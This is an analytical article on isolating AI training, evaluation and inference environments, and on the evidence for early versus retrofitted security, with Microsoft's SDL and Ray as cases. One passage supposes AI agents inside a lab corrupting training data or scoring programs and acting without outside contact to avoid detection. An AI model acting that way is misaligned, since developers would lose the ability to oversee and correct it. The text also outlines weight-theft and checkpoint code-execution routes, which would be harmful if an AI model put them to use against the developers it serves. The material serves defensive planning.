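# Separating Training and Inference Environments for AI Models: Security Design and Its Effect on Later Testing and Hardening

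## Training, inference and the threats to each

During training, computers adjust a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well at its tasks. During inference, servers load the finished weights and use them to answer requests from customers, staff and other programs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner's involvement. The training environment consists of the machines, networks, storage and accounts that produce or change weights, and the inference environment consists of those that run a trained model to answer requests. Developers also need an evaluation environment, the machines on which they test a model or an agent (a model that acts through tools), often by letting it run code.

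Security engineers can put boundaries between these environments so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others. They can use separate accounts, networks, hardware or buildings. How much protection this provides depends on who is attacking, what they are after, and how much has to cross the boundaries on an ordinary working day, which is a good deal.

### From raw data to an answered request

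*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into four zones. It is a draft, numbered SP 800-239, that the US standards agency NIST released for comment in July 2026. The computing zone contains the accelerators (mostly GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) and the fast networks between them. The storage zone keeps datasets and models. Everything that enters or leaves the data center passes through the access zone, and the management zone runs the software that schedules jobs, configures machines, manages identities and keeps logs. The layout comes from earlier NIST work on scientific supercomputers. Training and inference both take place in the computing zone, so the layout does not prevent a developer from running both on one pool of machines. To separate them, the developer has to add a boundary within both the computing zone and the storage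 zone.

When a developer starts on a new model, raw text, images and video enter through a data transfer node, a gateway in the access zone for moving large volumes of data, and go into bulk storage. Data engineers and their collection programs need write access to that storage and connections to the internet or to data vendors. Jobs in the computing zone then clean the data and split it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. After that, the data can be used without an outside connection, but the engineers still need one to install and update open-source software.

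Then the long training run begins. Thousands of accelerators read batches of data and exchange corrections to the weights after each step, so the links between them have to be extremely fast, while the speed of links to the outside hardly matters. Hardware in clusters of this density fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and a single failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. The training job therefore frequently saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to the storage zone. Each checkpoint from late in the run is a usable model that someone could steal.

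The job itself must read and write these files. Researchers compare them and debug from them, and administrators can reach every machine through the management zone. Experts disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. One way around the dispute is for researchers to do their normal work through software interfaces, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Few people could then copy the weights on their own, and the security team could concentrate on the interfaces.

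Training and inference overlap during post-training, because the developer often has to run the model in order to train it. The developer refines the model on chosen examples and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the training job updates the weights. If the task is programming or using a website, the rollouts also need sandboxes (isolated workspaces where generated code can run) and perhaps connections to outside tools. Some developers also feed users' reactions back into training at this stage. A process that can change the weights therefore has connections that pre-training does not need.

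Finally, someone picks a checkpoint for release. Guo and Tomlinson want a human to approve this step, because a mistake can put an incorrect or unapproved model in front of users. The file moves from training storage to the inference servers, which load it into accelerator memory and keep it there. A user's request arrives at the AI gateway, which is normally in the access zone. The gateway applies rate limits and content filters, then routes the request to a server. The server may fetch documents from a customer's database before it answers. The answer returns through the gateway, and the operator often logs both the request and the answer.

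The inference environment needs to read the weights but not change them, and it needs no training data, training code or researcher access. It stores a growing number of users' prompts and must be reachable from the internet at all times.

### What attackers want, and where they find it

A threat model is a description of what a developer wants to protect, who might attack it, and how. An AI developer needs to guard against theft of weights, user data and methods, as well as poisoned data, altered weights and sabotage. The attackers may be outsiders, insiders, suppliers or AI agents.

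Both environments hold weights, but inference exposes them more. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe weights in training as constantly changing and kept on a few tightly managed clusters. A released model sits unchanged in many copies, often on accelerators that the developer rents in someone else's data center, and lies unencrypted in their memory. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since a training run also leaves complete, unchanging checkpoints in storage. Even so, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that stealing a model that a company uses only internally is probably no easier than stealing one it serves to the public, and may be harder. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* likewise says new exposure begins at deployment, and recommends isolated environments and encrypted weights at that stage.

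An attacker who can read a model's weights still has to get them off the server. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access and so must send the whole model out over the server's network. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and a transfer that large is harder to hide than the theft of a customer list. But an inference server normally sends data to outside users, which gives the attacker some cover.

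It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The two statements are compatible if leaks are counted separately from break-ins. There are too few public cases to show whether thieves more often target training or inference environments.

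The inference environment must hold the released model's weights, so separating it from training does not protect them from an attacker who breaks into inference. Separation does protect the unreleased models, checkpoints, datasets and code that exist only in the training environment. It also prevents an attacker who compromises a researcher's account from using it to reach customers' prompts.

Poisoned data is almost entirely a threat to training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that an insider, or an AI system working inside the company, could corrupt synthetic training data, the tasks used in reinforcement learning, or the programs that score the results. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes outside attackers who manipulate the feedback that a lab collects from its users, gradually shifting the model's behavior without entering any internal system. The harmful input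 travels from inference to training through a channel that the developer built on purpose. Integrity checks don't catch all poisoned data. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that keeps a verifiable record of a training run, guards against tampering with files but accepts a dataset that was malicious from the start and is otherwise valid.

An attacker can alter a model's weights as it moves from training to inference. In what *AI Integrity* calls a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real file with it. The suggested defense is to sign each checkpoint cryptographically and verify its origin at every stage, which works whether or not the environments are separate. After release, attackers can alter the weights in memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer-style attacks, which disturb stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory, badly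 reduced the accuracy of models on GPUs.

User data is mainly at risk during inference, unless the developer copies conversations into a training set. Guo and Tomlinson describe mutual distrust on shared infrastructure, where users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights kept safe, and the data center's operator has to guard against hostile code from both. If an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next tenant may read what remains.

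Theft of methods is mostly a threat to the training side, and it is the threat that separation reduces least. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better or cheaper. These techniques are valuable because between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The remedy the paper puts first is compartmentalization, which means that fewer people and machines hold each piece of knowledge. Separating training and inference servers is at most a small part of that.

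Attackers can sabotage either training or inference. *AI Integrity* mentions that an attacker could slow a developer down by planting bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure, and these could go unnoticed for some time. At inference, the simpler method is to flood the service with requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

Training and inference environments install software from the same public sources, so a compromised supplier can threaten both. In December 2022, attackers added a malicious component, torchtriton, to the supply chain of PyTorch, the standard open-source library for building models. More recently, *(A)iSpy* (2026) recounts, a compromised release of LiteLLM, another widely available package, stole credentials from the systems that installed it. The same paper notes that PyTorch checkpoints in the common Pickle format can contain executable code. Because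 the checkpoint is the one file that has to cross from training to inference, an attacker in the training environment could use it to run code in the inference environment.

AI agents are the newest kind of attacker and the hardest to classify. Guo and Tomlinson class them as insiders, and Shah and colleagues recommend that engineers treat a model as an untrusted insider even if its training seems to have gone well. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that even the insider label understates the difficulty. An agent may have an employee's access but act at a scale no employee could, and it may choose its next move without contacting an outside controller, which removes one of the signals defenders watch for. An agent that helps with research also runs on inference servers while working on training code, so its permissions cross any boundary between the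 two environments.

### RAND's attack vectors and Security Levels

Most threat models for weights now use terms from RAND's 2024 report, which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover flaws particular to AI systems, hard-to-get access such as wiretaps, physical entry, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted job candidates. One vector, additional and less secure copies of sensitive data, bears directly on separation, because strong protection of the training cluster does not protect copies of the weights on a weaker server.

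RAND then defined five Security Levels by the attacker that a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker | Isolation added | Testing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Sensitive data stay inside the organization | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, not on local devices | Mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
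| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Dedicated devices for weights, interfaces that resist copying | Elite outside team with access to design and code |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate | Trial thefts of the weights, automated and manual |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | Active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

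The difficulty behind the exception at SL5 is that a developer can isolate stored weights completely, but a model that serves customers needs some outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Later designs, including the SL5 Standard, take their targets from this scale. The SL5 Standard puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in an isolated subnetwork called the weight enclave.

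The RAND scale covers theft, copying and imitation of weights, but leaves out data poisoning and most of the other losses above. Its feasibility scores are rough midpoints of expert opinion rather than measurements. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also considered five environments (training, research, internal use, public service, and copies running on another organization's premises), while this account uses broader categories.

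### Four kinds of separation

Separate accounts are the lightest form of separation. Training and inference have their own identities, passwords and permissions, and no routine account works in both. A password phished from a researcher therefore gives no access to production, and credentials taken from an inference server cannot be used to fetch a checkpoint. Separate accounts fail if one administrator's account covers both sides, or if the attacker needs no credentials, such as one whose code breaks out of its container (a software partition) into the underlying machine.

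If training and inference run on separate networks, an intruder on an internet-facing server has no route to training storage, or only one through a few guarded gateways. Those gateways can limit how much data leaves in a given time (an egress limit). At one gigabyte an hour, a one-terabyte model would take about six weeks to leave, though compression would shorten that. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them a very useful form of prevention that barely hinders legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and damaging. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which allows no network connection to the outside.

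The management zone is a weak point in network separation. Each server has a small control processor that lets administrators restart the server or change its firmware, even when the main operating system is off. These processors have their own network. If training and inference share that network, an attacker who takes it over may reach both environments, even if their main networks are carefully separated.

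Separate hardware prevents leaks between jobs on the same equipment, whether through data left in accelerator memory, escapes from one container into another, or spying from another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links. A developer that cannot have machines to itself can partly substitute a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. This is used with attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software a machine is running and the developer checks it before sending any secrets. Jain and colleagues point out that the GPU versions of these environments control who may read the accelerator's memory but leave its contents unencrypted, so someone with physical access and the right probe might still recover the weights.

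The remaining threat is people with physical access to the machines, and separate buildings are the defense against it. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network without loss using only the traffic between a server's processor and its GPU. If training has its own site, guards and staff, a technician at a rented inference site has no physical access to the training machines. But large developers also spread single training runs over several sites, and an attacker could intercept traffic on any long-distance link between them. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling to a companion effort, so the NIST draft gives no guidance on physical separation.

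All four restrict paths and access, but none checks what passes through a permitted path, so poisoned feedback and a tampered checkpoint remain dangerous even when the environments are well separated.

### The question of timing

A developer can draw these boundaries before building a system or years afterwards. Design-stage security, also called secure by design, means defining security requirements and threat models before the system exists. A retrofit adds security to a system already in use. Hardening removes weaknesses and unneeded functions from an existing system. In infrastructure red-teaming, authorized testers attack the computing systems around a model rather than trying to make the model misbehave.

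Guo and Tomlinson assert that building security in from the beginning lowers the cost of fixing flaws, but they give no figures. Early separation could plausibly make later testing easier and more thorough by shrinking the attack surface, which is the set of all points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. A red team's work grows with that surface. RAND bases its case for SL4 on this reasoning, arguing that engineers should shrink the surface until people can review, harden and attack all of what remains, often by hand. Separation may also make flaws easier to repair. If a stolen inference credential gives access to nothing else, engineers only need to replace it, but if it gives access to the training cluster, they may need to build a new architecture while researchers and customers still depend on the old one.

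A boundary drawn early, however, reflects the threats and workloads of its day, and reinforcement learning with tools has already changed what training needs to connect to. Strong isolation can also hinder testing. Gekker and colleagues' list of obstacles to sealed computing includes a lack of monitoring tools that work inside it and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident when nobody can see inside.

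Red-teaming has limits under any security design. Gekker and colleagues report that commercial teams can generally imitate criminal groups and some state-backed ones, but that none can fully simulate the most capable states. They also report that companies often give their testers too few resources or forbid the more aggressive attacks. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells such testing, and the paper discloses that interest. These limits still affect any comparison of early and late security, because a short list of findings may mean that the design is good or that the testers had little time and narrow permission. Readers can judge which is more likely if they know what the red team could attack, how long it had, what it found and what the repairs cost.

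## Microsoft's security overhaul and the cost of early and late fixes

Most AI companies are too new to have long records of what early and late security work cost them. Ordinary software companies have logged flaws and repair times since the 1970s, and most claims about the value of early security draw on those records. Microsoft is the usual example because it overhauled its security methods in the early 2000s and then published counts of flaws from before and after the change.

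### The security push of 2002

Microsoft already had a team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that trained programmers and helped them review designs and code. In late 2001 the team concluded that the next server version of Windows needed more than this, Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told the programming website DevX. In early 2002 Microsoft interrupted normal development for a "security push." Programmers, testers, managers and documentation writers all took security training, then modeled threats, reviewed code and attacked their own software. The effort delayed Windows Server 2003 and put the next version of SQL Server, Microsoft's database, on hold, according to company executives in CRN's *Microsoft: New Launches Evidence Of Security Commitment*.

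Public figures for the cost are incomplete. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Morana (2006) put Microsoft's spending on security training for developers at $100 million. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, write that the security pushes disrupted plans, staffing and schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management. They give no total cost and say only that the benefits outweighed the costs.

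The security push for Windows Server 2003 began when the code was functionally complete and already in beta testing. Lipner and Howard call this timing a historical accident. So a product that people cite as proof of the value of early security got much of its security work late, in a single push.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company launched a permanent version of this work, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in July 2004. The SDL spreads the work over a whole project, whereas the pushes had concentrated it in a short period.

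When a project begins, a central security team assigns it an adviser. The engineers define the software's structure, identify the components on which security depends, and document the attack surface. Then they model threats one component at a time. They list what the component must protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach it, the ways an attacker could do harm, and how likely each is. For each threat they choose a countermeasure, which may be a security feature such as encryption or ordinary code that must work correctly and so needs extra review and testing. Most of this happens before coding, although Microsoft's teams often return to the design later.

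During coding, programmers follow rules for avoiding error-prone constructions, scan the source code with automated tools, and review it by hand. They also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Microsoft kept the security push near the end of the process, partly because it lets engineers examine code carried over from earlier versions. Two to six months before completion, the central team conducts a Final Security Review, which for a major product includes penetration testing (authorized attacks on the software). By 2005 Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs inside organizations, or connects to a network.

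Lipner and Howard see little value in penetration testing as a way to find flaws. Their colleagues on the security team considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the SDL and thought code review, scanning tools and fuzzing more thorough than attacks by testers. Lipner and Howard argue that if testers find many flaws in the final review, the earlier work has failed, and the engineers should redo that work as well as fix the particular flaws.

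This is relevant to whether early security work improves later red-teaming. Testers can use a threat model to decide where to look, and a company can trace a long list of findings back to the step that went wrong. But Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the ranking is based on the observations and opinions of Microsoft's own security staff. They did not measure how many hours of testing the threat models saved, or whether testers who had them found more.

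### Fewer bulletins, for several possible reasons

In 2004 Microsoft compared products from before and after the overhaul using its security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws in a released product. For SQL Server and the Exchange email server, it compared the periods before and after Service Pack 3, a bundle of fixes that included the results of each team's security push.

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
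|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days of each on the market | 40 critical or important | 9 critical or important |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Other sources give different figures. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) gives the Windows period as 292 days. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* lists 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61 percent, compared with 78 percent in the table. In a later interview, Microsoft claimed 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. Lipner and Howard also changed the other periods, to 24 months for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange. Every version shows a large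 drop, but several things besides better engineering could have contributed to it.

Microsoft counted security bulletins, but a bulletin can cover several flaws, and flaws that nobody has reported or that the company fixes quietly never appear in one. Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq security mailing list, disliked using bulletins as an indicator for this reason, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). He knew of undocumented fixes inside service packs. Microsoft also had to re-rate the Windows 2000 bulletins because it introduced its four-level severity scale after issuing them. It says it applied the same rules to both products, but its staff knew which product they were rating.

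The two counts also cover different years. Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000, so its 320 days fall almost entirely in 2000, when Microsoft issued a record 100 bulletins for all its products. In 2003 it issued 51. If the Windows count had followed the company total, it would have fallen from 40 to about 20, but it fell to 9. This adjustment is rough and may understate the overhaul's effect, since the company total includes Windows and other products that went through the same overhaul. Still, it suggests that the general decline cannot explain the whole improvement.

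Nobody controlled for attackers' interest, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A new server product has fewer installations worth attacking, but by 2003 many people were examining Microsoft's software closely. The two Windows products also differed in what they exposed to attackers. The Final Security Review led Microsoft to change the default settings of Windows Server 2003, and in its first two years the built-in web server had only one security bulletin, for a component that customers had to install themselves. Some of the improvement therefore came from turning features off by default, which engineers can do late in a project without rewriting much code.

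The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each follow one product over time, so differences between products are less of a problem. But researchers had already found the easier flaws by the time the service packs came out, so the counts would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The counts are also small, and Lipner and Howard thought it premature to draw firm conclusions.

Later evidence is more favorable to Microsoft. Webb (2008), citing a count by Jeff Jones, reported that SQL Server 2000 had needed no bulletin since January 2004 and that SQL Server 2005 had never had one. Microsoft had put SQL Server 2005 on hold for security work, so among the products counted, it comes closest to one that got attention well before release. Lipner has also pointed to fuzz testing by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who found significantly fewer vulnerabilities than before. Fuzz testing is better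 evidence than bulletins in one respect, because the result does not depend on how many attackers are interested or what the vendor discloses.

The three comparisons in the table mostly measure late security work, on one product close to release and two that customers were already using. I think they are decent evidence that a well-funded retrofit can remove many flaws. They don't show whether starting earlier would have been cheaper, because Microsoft reported no repair costs and had no similar product with early security work for comparison.

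A late fix also has to reach the people who need it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through unpatched copies of SQL Server and, according to a competitor at Oracle, shut some customers down for days. Microsoft had released the service pack containing the fix four days earlier. Gordon Mangione, who ran the SQL Server business, told CRN that the release followed a year of security work.

### Where the cost multipliers came from

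Advocates of early security usually cite an older claim that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the software. The reasoning is that once the software is written, changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals.

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that fixes cost more the later they are made, and he made the pattern famous with a chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart combined data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. On larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold between the first requirements and the delivery of the code. It rose much less on small projects. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) reproduces later estimates in which a fix that costs 1 unit at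 the requirements stage costs 5–7 in design, 10–26 in coding, 50–177 in testing and 100–1,000 once the software is in use.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations for the claim and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. The four companies' data points are not available for reanalysis, and for two of the companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. The paper found nine sources with real project data in total, including the four behind Boehm's chart. It also found a 2004 NASA paper with a table of nine supposed studies of the effect. Only Boehm's rested on real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

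Real data on how much more late fixes cost vary widely. At workshops on software defects, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that fixes after delivery on large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much as early ones, although they did not provide the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

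The multiplier attributed to IBM has a weaker origin. By its ratios, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design will cost 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. In *Rubric*, a set of research notes, Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind software folklore, traced the ratios to a popular textbook by Roger Pressman. Pressman cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute," an internal training program. An instructor there may have presented numbers from somewhere else, and any project data behind them would date from 1981 at the latest, perhaps from the 1960s. Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter Computer Things, says the IBM study does not exist.

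Successive citations made the course notes look like research. Bossavit found that Dan Geer, Kevin Soo Hoo and Andrew Jaquith called them a "monograph" in a 2003 article and did not mention Pressman. In a 2006 online article, Mukesh Soni wrote that the institute "has reported" the figures, in a garbled sentence that contradicts the chart beside it. Bossavit searched for a distinctive phrase from that sentence and found about 130 matches on the web and nine in scholarly articles.

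Soo Hoo and Jaquith, with Andrew Sudbury, a student at MIT, also produced what is probably the most quoted estimate of the return on early security work. Jaquith worked for @stake, a security consultancy, which spent 18 months collecting more than 500 records of software flaws from nearly 100 client companies. Berinato reports in *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending*, an article for the magazine CIO, that the researchers found little earlier research on the cost of security flaws, so they assumed that a security bug is no different from any other bug. This let them use general research on software quality, including a 1981 finding that a dollar spent on a fix during design saves $99 later.

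CIO reported that the return on security spending was 21 percent at the design stage, 15 percent during implementation and 12 percent during testing. A typical business application had seven significant security bugs, and its designers might choose to fix four of them. Fixing those four would cost $24,000 during testing and $160,000 after deployment.

The ratio between these two dollar figures is 6.67, the same as the ratio in Pressman's list between the cost after release (100) and the cost during testing (15). The match may be a coincidence, but two of the three researchers cited the IBM notes in their 2003 article, and it looks very much as though the dollar figures were calculated from the multiplier. If so, the $160,000 is not independent evidence that late fixes cost more. The difference in returns is also smaller than a hundredfold multiplier might suggest, and even on these assumptions,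 security work at the testing stage paid for itself. The figures later circulated together, and SC Media's *Costs versus benefits in securing your applications* presents the 60-to-100 multiplier alongside the return on investment as though each supported the other.

NIST's 2002 study of inadequate software testing is another common source of multipliers. In a comment on Bossavit's notes in *Rubric*, a reader traces the fifteenfold figure to it. The research institute RTI surveyed software developers and users in financial services and in car and aircraft manufacturing for the study, then scaled their answers up to the whole US economy to estimate a cost of $59.5 billion a year. This was a reasonable way to estimate what better testing tools would be worth to the country, but it is weaker evidence for the cost of delay because RTI relied on companies' own estimates and did not follow individual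 defects from mistake to repair.

### Repair times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues followed individual defects using records from 171 software projects at 45 organizations in six countries between 2006 and 2014. The projects included banking systems, web portals, medical devices and design tools. Half had six people or fewer, and half lasted no more than about two months. Developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed.

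The researchers calculated the average time per fix by dividing the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. This average includes the time spent finding the defect, repairing it and checking the repair. They then took all the defects from one stage, such as design, and compared how long the fixes took at each later stage. They counted a difference as real only if it was statistically significant at the 99 percent level and more than trivially small.

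Design mistakes took a median of 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing, when the whole product was running. For coding mistakes the figures were 10 and 13. The time to fix requirements mistakes rose from 13 minutes to 24, and to 33 if they were found when teams combined their code. The only statistically significant difference was for planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix in the first tests of the code (24 minutes) as in a requirements review (8 minutes). Because medians can hide a few very slow fixes, the researchers also looked at the slowest tenth, and found no increase greater than threefold there either.

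The study's way of measuring makes the result somewhat stronger. Dividing the whole length of a test by the number of defects tends to exaggerate the time spent on each defect found in slow tests, which should have made late fixes look worse. But repair times varied enormously, so the study could easily have missed a real doubling for some kinds of mistake, though a hundredfold rise would have been hard to miss.

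The main limitation is that the records stop before delivery, so they don't cover repairs to software that customers are already using, which is the case that matters most for a retrofit. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's chart also shows a huge rise before delivery, and they found no trace of it. This is a fair argument against the chart, but it isn't evidence about fixes after release. The researchers also ignored how severe the defects were, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

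All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their work at every stage and a coach checks their records. The institute that developed the method employs two of the study's four authors, as they disclose. The teams removed 44 percent of their defects before coding began. Late fixes may have taken little effort partly because the teams had reviewed their work so thoroughly early on, in which case the study would support early work, though not the multiplier. Menzies and colleagues suggest that delay may matter only on very large systems, or that modern tools have made late changes easier than they were in the punched-card era.

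ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on a programmers' association blog, also dismisses the larger multipliers and adds that finding mistakes early costs money too. People may not read a requirements document closely but will happily try out a running program, and some errors only appear when the parts are combined.

### Coding errors and architectural flaws

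Forgetting to check the length of an input is a coding error, and fixing it may take a few lines of code. An architectural flaw is a mistake in how the parts of a system fit together, such as a design in which any machine on a network can read any file. Engineers may have to change many components to fix it, along with everything that depends on the old arrangement. Heitzenrater and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that half of all vulnerabilities come from design and half from coding.

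Most of the measurements above concern small repairs. A fix that takes ten or fifteen minutes, including the time to find the problem, does not change the architecture, even if the developers logged the problem as a design defect. Microsoft's pushes did include threat modeling, but the basic structure of the products was already settled. In Microsoft's *Securing Existing Code*, one of the company's engineers makes a similar distinction, explaining that a team can deal with implementation problems at any time. For instance, it can run a better fuzzer on an older product and ship the repairs in a service pack, as Microsoft did with Office 2003 and Office 2007. Even turning off an old file format in a service pack is riskier, because some customers still need it.

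Menzies and colleagues accept that architecture may be an exception. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a bad early decision about the ship may be too expensive to reverse, but a team can keep revising the software for a radar display as long as the interfaces are well defined. The closest thing to a measurement is a study they cite by Royce of a missile defense system with a million lines of code. Design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes made in coding and testing, and the cost of fixes rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the project's effort to remove architectural risks early. This supports dealing with architecture first, but it comes from one project, and the difference in effort was about twofold, far less than a hundredfold.

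Models can fill some gaps in the data, though their inputs are estimates. In *Software Security Investment*, Heitzenrater and Simpson calculate the return on different mixtures of design reviews and later tests. A review costs three units and is 60 percent effective, while a test costs one unit and is 30 percent effective. Both reduce the developer's uncertainty about where an attacker will strike, and both make each successive attack more expensive. The attacker's cost rises from one attack to the next by √(1 + 0.6 × reviews + 0.3 × tests), so each additional review or test adds less than the one before.

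With no reviews or tests, the model gives a return of 25.1 on all security spending, including defenses added after release. One review and one test raise it to 34.5. Five reviews and one test give 40.6, while one review and five tests give 39.4. The best mixture that Heitzenrater and Simpson list is eight reviews and 24 tests, at 44.6. With 25 of each, the return falls to 42.6. In the model, security work before release raises the return up to a point, but favoring reviews or tests makes little difference. The model also assumes a new, stand-alone system in which engineers correctly fix every problem they find, which is not much like a working AI cluster.

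Separating training from inference is an architectural change. A developer who does it late has to divide accounts and storage, reroute networks, and find every script and job that relied on the old connections. The developer may also have to wait a long time for new hardware, or rely on users to change their own installations, as happened when Ray, an open-source system for running AI jobs on many machines, added authentication long after its release. None of the studies above measured a project like this. I think delay probably raises the cost much more here than it does for an ordinary bug, but the usual multipliers can't be used to estimate how much more.

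### Official guidance and AI systems

Official guidance for AI makes stronger claims. In section 4.6 of their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson say that, besides making repairs cheaper, security by design will reduce the risk of breaches, improve product quality, make it easier to comply with regulations and cut long-term maintenance. They cite no study for these claims. They also recommend "verification by design," in which a data center's builders plan for testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages. This is more directly relevant to red-teaming, since testers can learn more from a system that already records what happens inside it, but Guo and Tomlinson don't measure this benefit either.

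The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led in 2023 with agencies from other countries, begin with secure design and ask developers to model the threats to their system. They present this work as a way to avoid costly redesigns later. Because that claim concerns architecture, it is narrower and more plausible than the claim that every bug costs a fixed multiple more to fix late. The guidelines offer it as advice, however, and do not estimate the saving.

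Even for ordinary software, some basic quantities remain unmeasured. The Third Bit's *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025) reports that its author asked a dozen software researchers how much time programmers spend on hardening, meaning making programs cope with errors, and none knew of a study that had measured it. The only available figure came from a 1995 book, which said that error-handling code often makes up more than two-thirds of a production system. Hardening in this sense overlaps only partly with security hardening.

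AI tools that write and repair code should make late fixes cheaper, at least for coding errors. By 2014, Menzies and colleagues suspected that better tools had flattened Boehm's curve, and a model that can find a flaw, rewrite the code and run the tests should flatten it further. Such a model could also help with architectural changes by finding all the code that depends on an old connection. It helps less with the parts of a retrofit outside the code, such as installing new hardware, getting customers to update, or persuading researchers to give up access they are used to.

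Attackers have the same tools. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first confirmed attack on it has fallen sharply since 2018, and that AI makes new attacks faster and cheaper to develop. A late repair may therefore take fewer engineering hours than it once did but still be more dangerous, because the developer has less time to install it everywhere before attacks begin.

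## Ray and shared AI platforms: isolation added after release

Ray is an open-source system for running jobs on many machines. AI developers use it for data preparation, training, reinforcement learning and inference. A Ray cluster is a group of machines with one head node, which accepts jobs and distributes them to the others. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, also sells a hosted version.

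For years, open-source Ray had no built-in authentication, so it did not check who was sending a command. Anyscale began adding authentication in 2025, when many companies already depended on Ray. Ray's history is therefore a rare public record of a security retrofit to AI infrastructure.

### A trusted network as a design assumption

Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send it through a web dashboard or the Jobs API, which lets other programs submit work. Anyone who could reach these over the network could run code on the cluster's machines and use the data, models and credentials stored there.

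Ray's developers knew this and documented it. Ray's *Security*, a page of the official documentation, states that Ray depends on a safe network and trusted code, and that operators must enforce isolation from outside the cluster. Ray can run several jobs side by side in a cluster, but it isn't designed to isolate them from each other or limit what each developer can do. The developers recommend using a separate cluster for any work that needs isolation. A company that trains and serves models on a single Ray cluster therefore has no boundary between training and serving.

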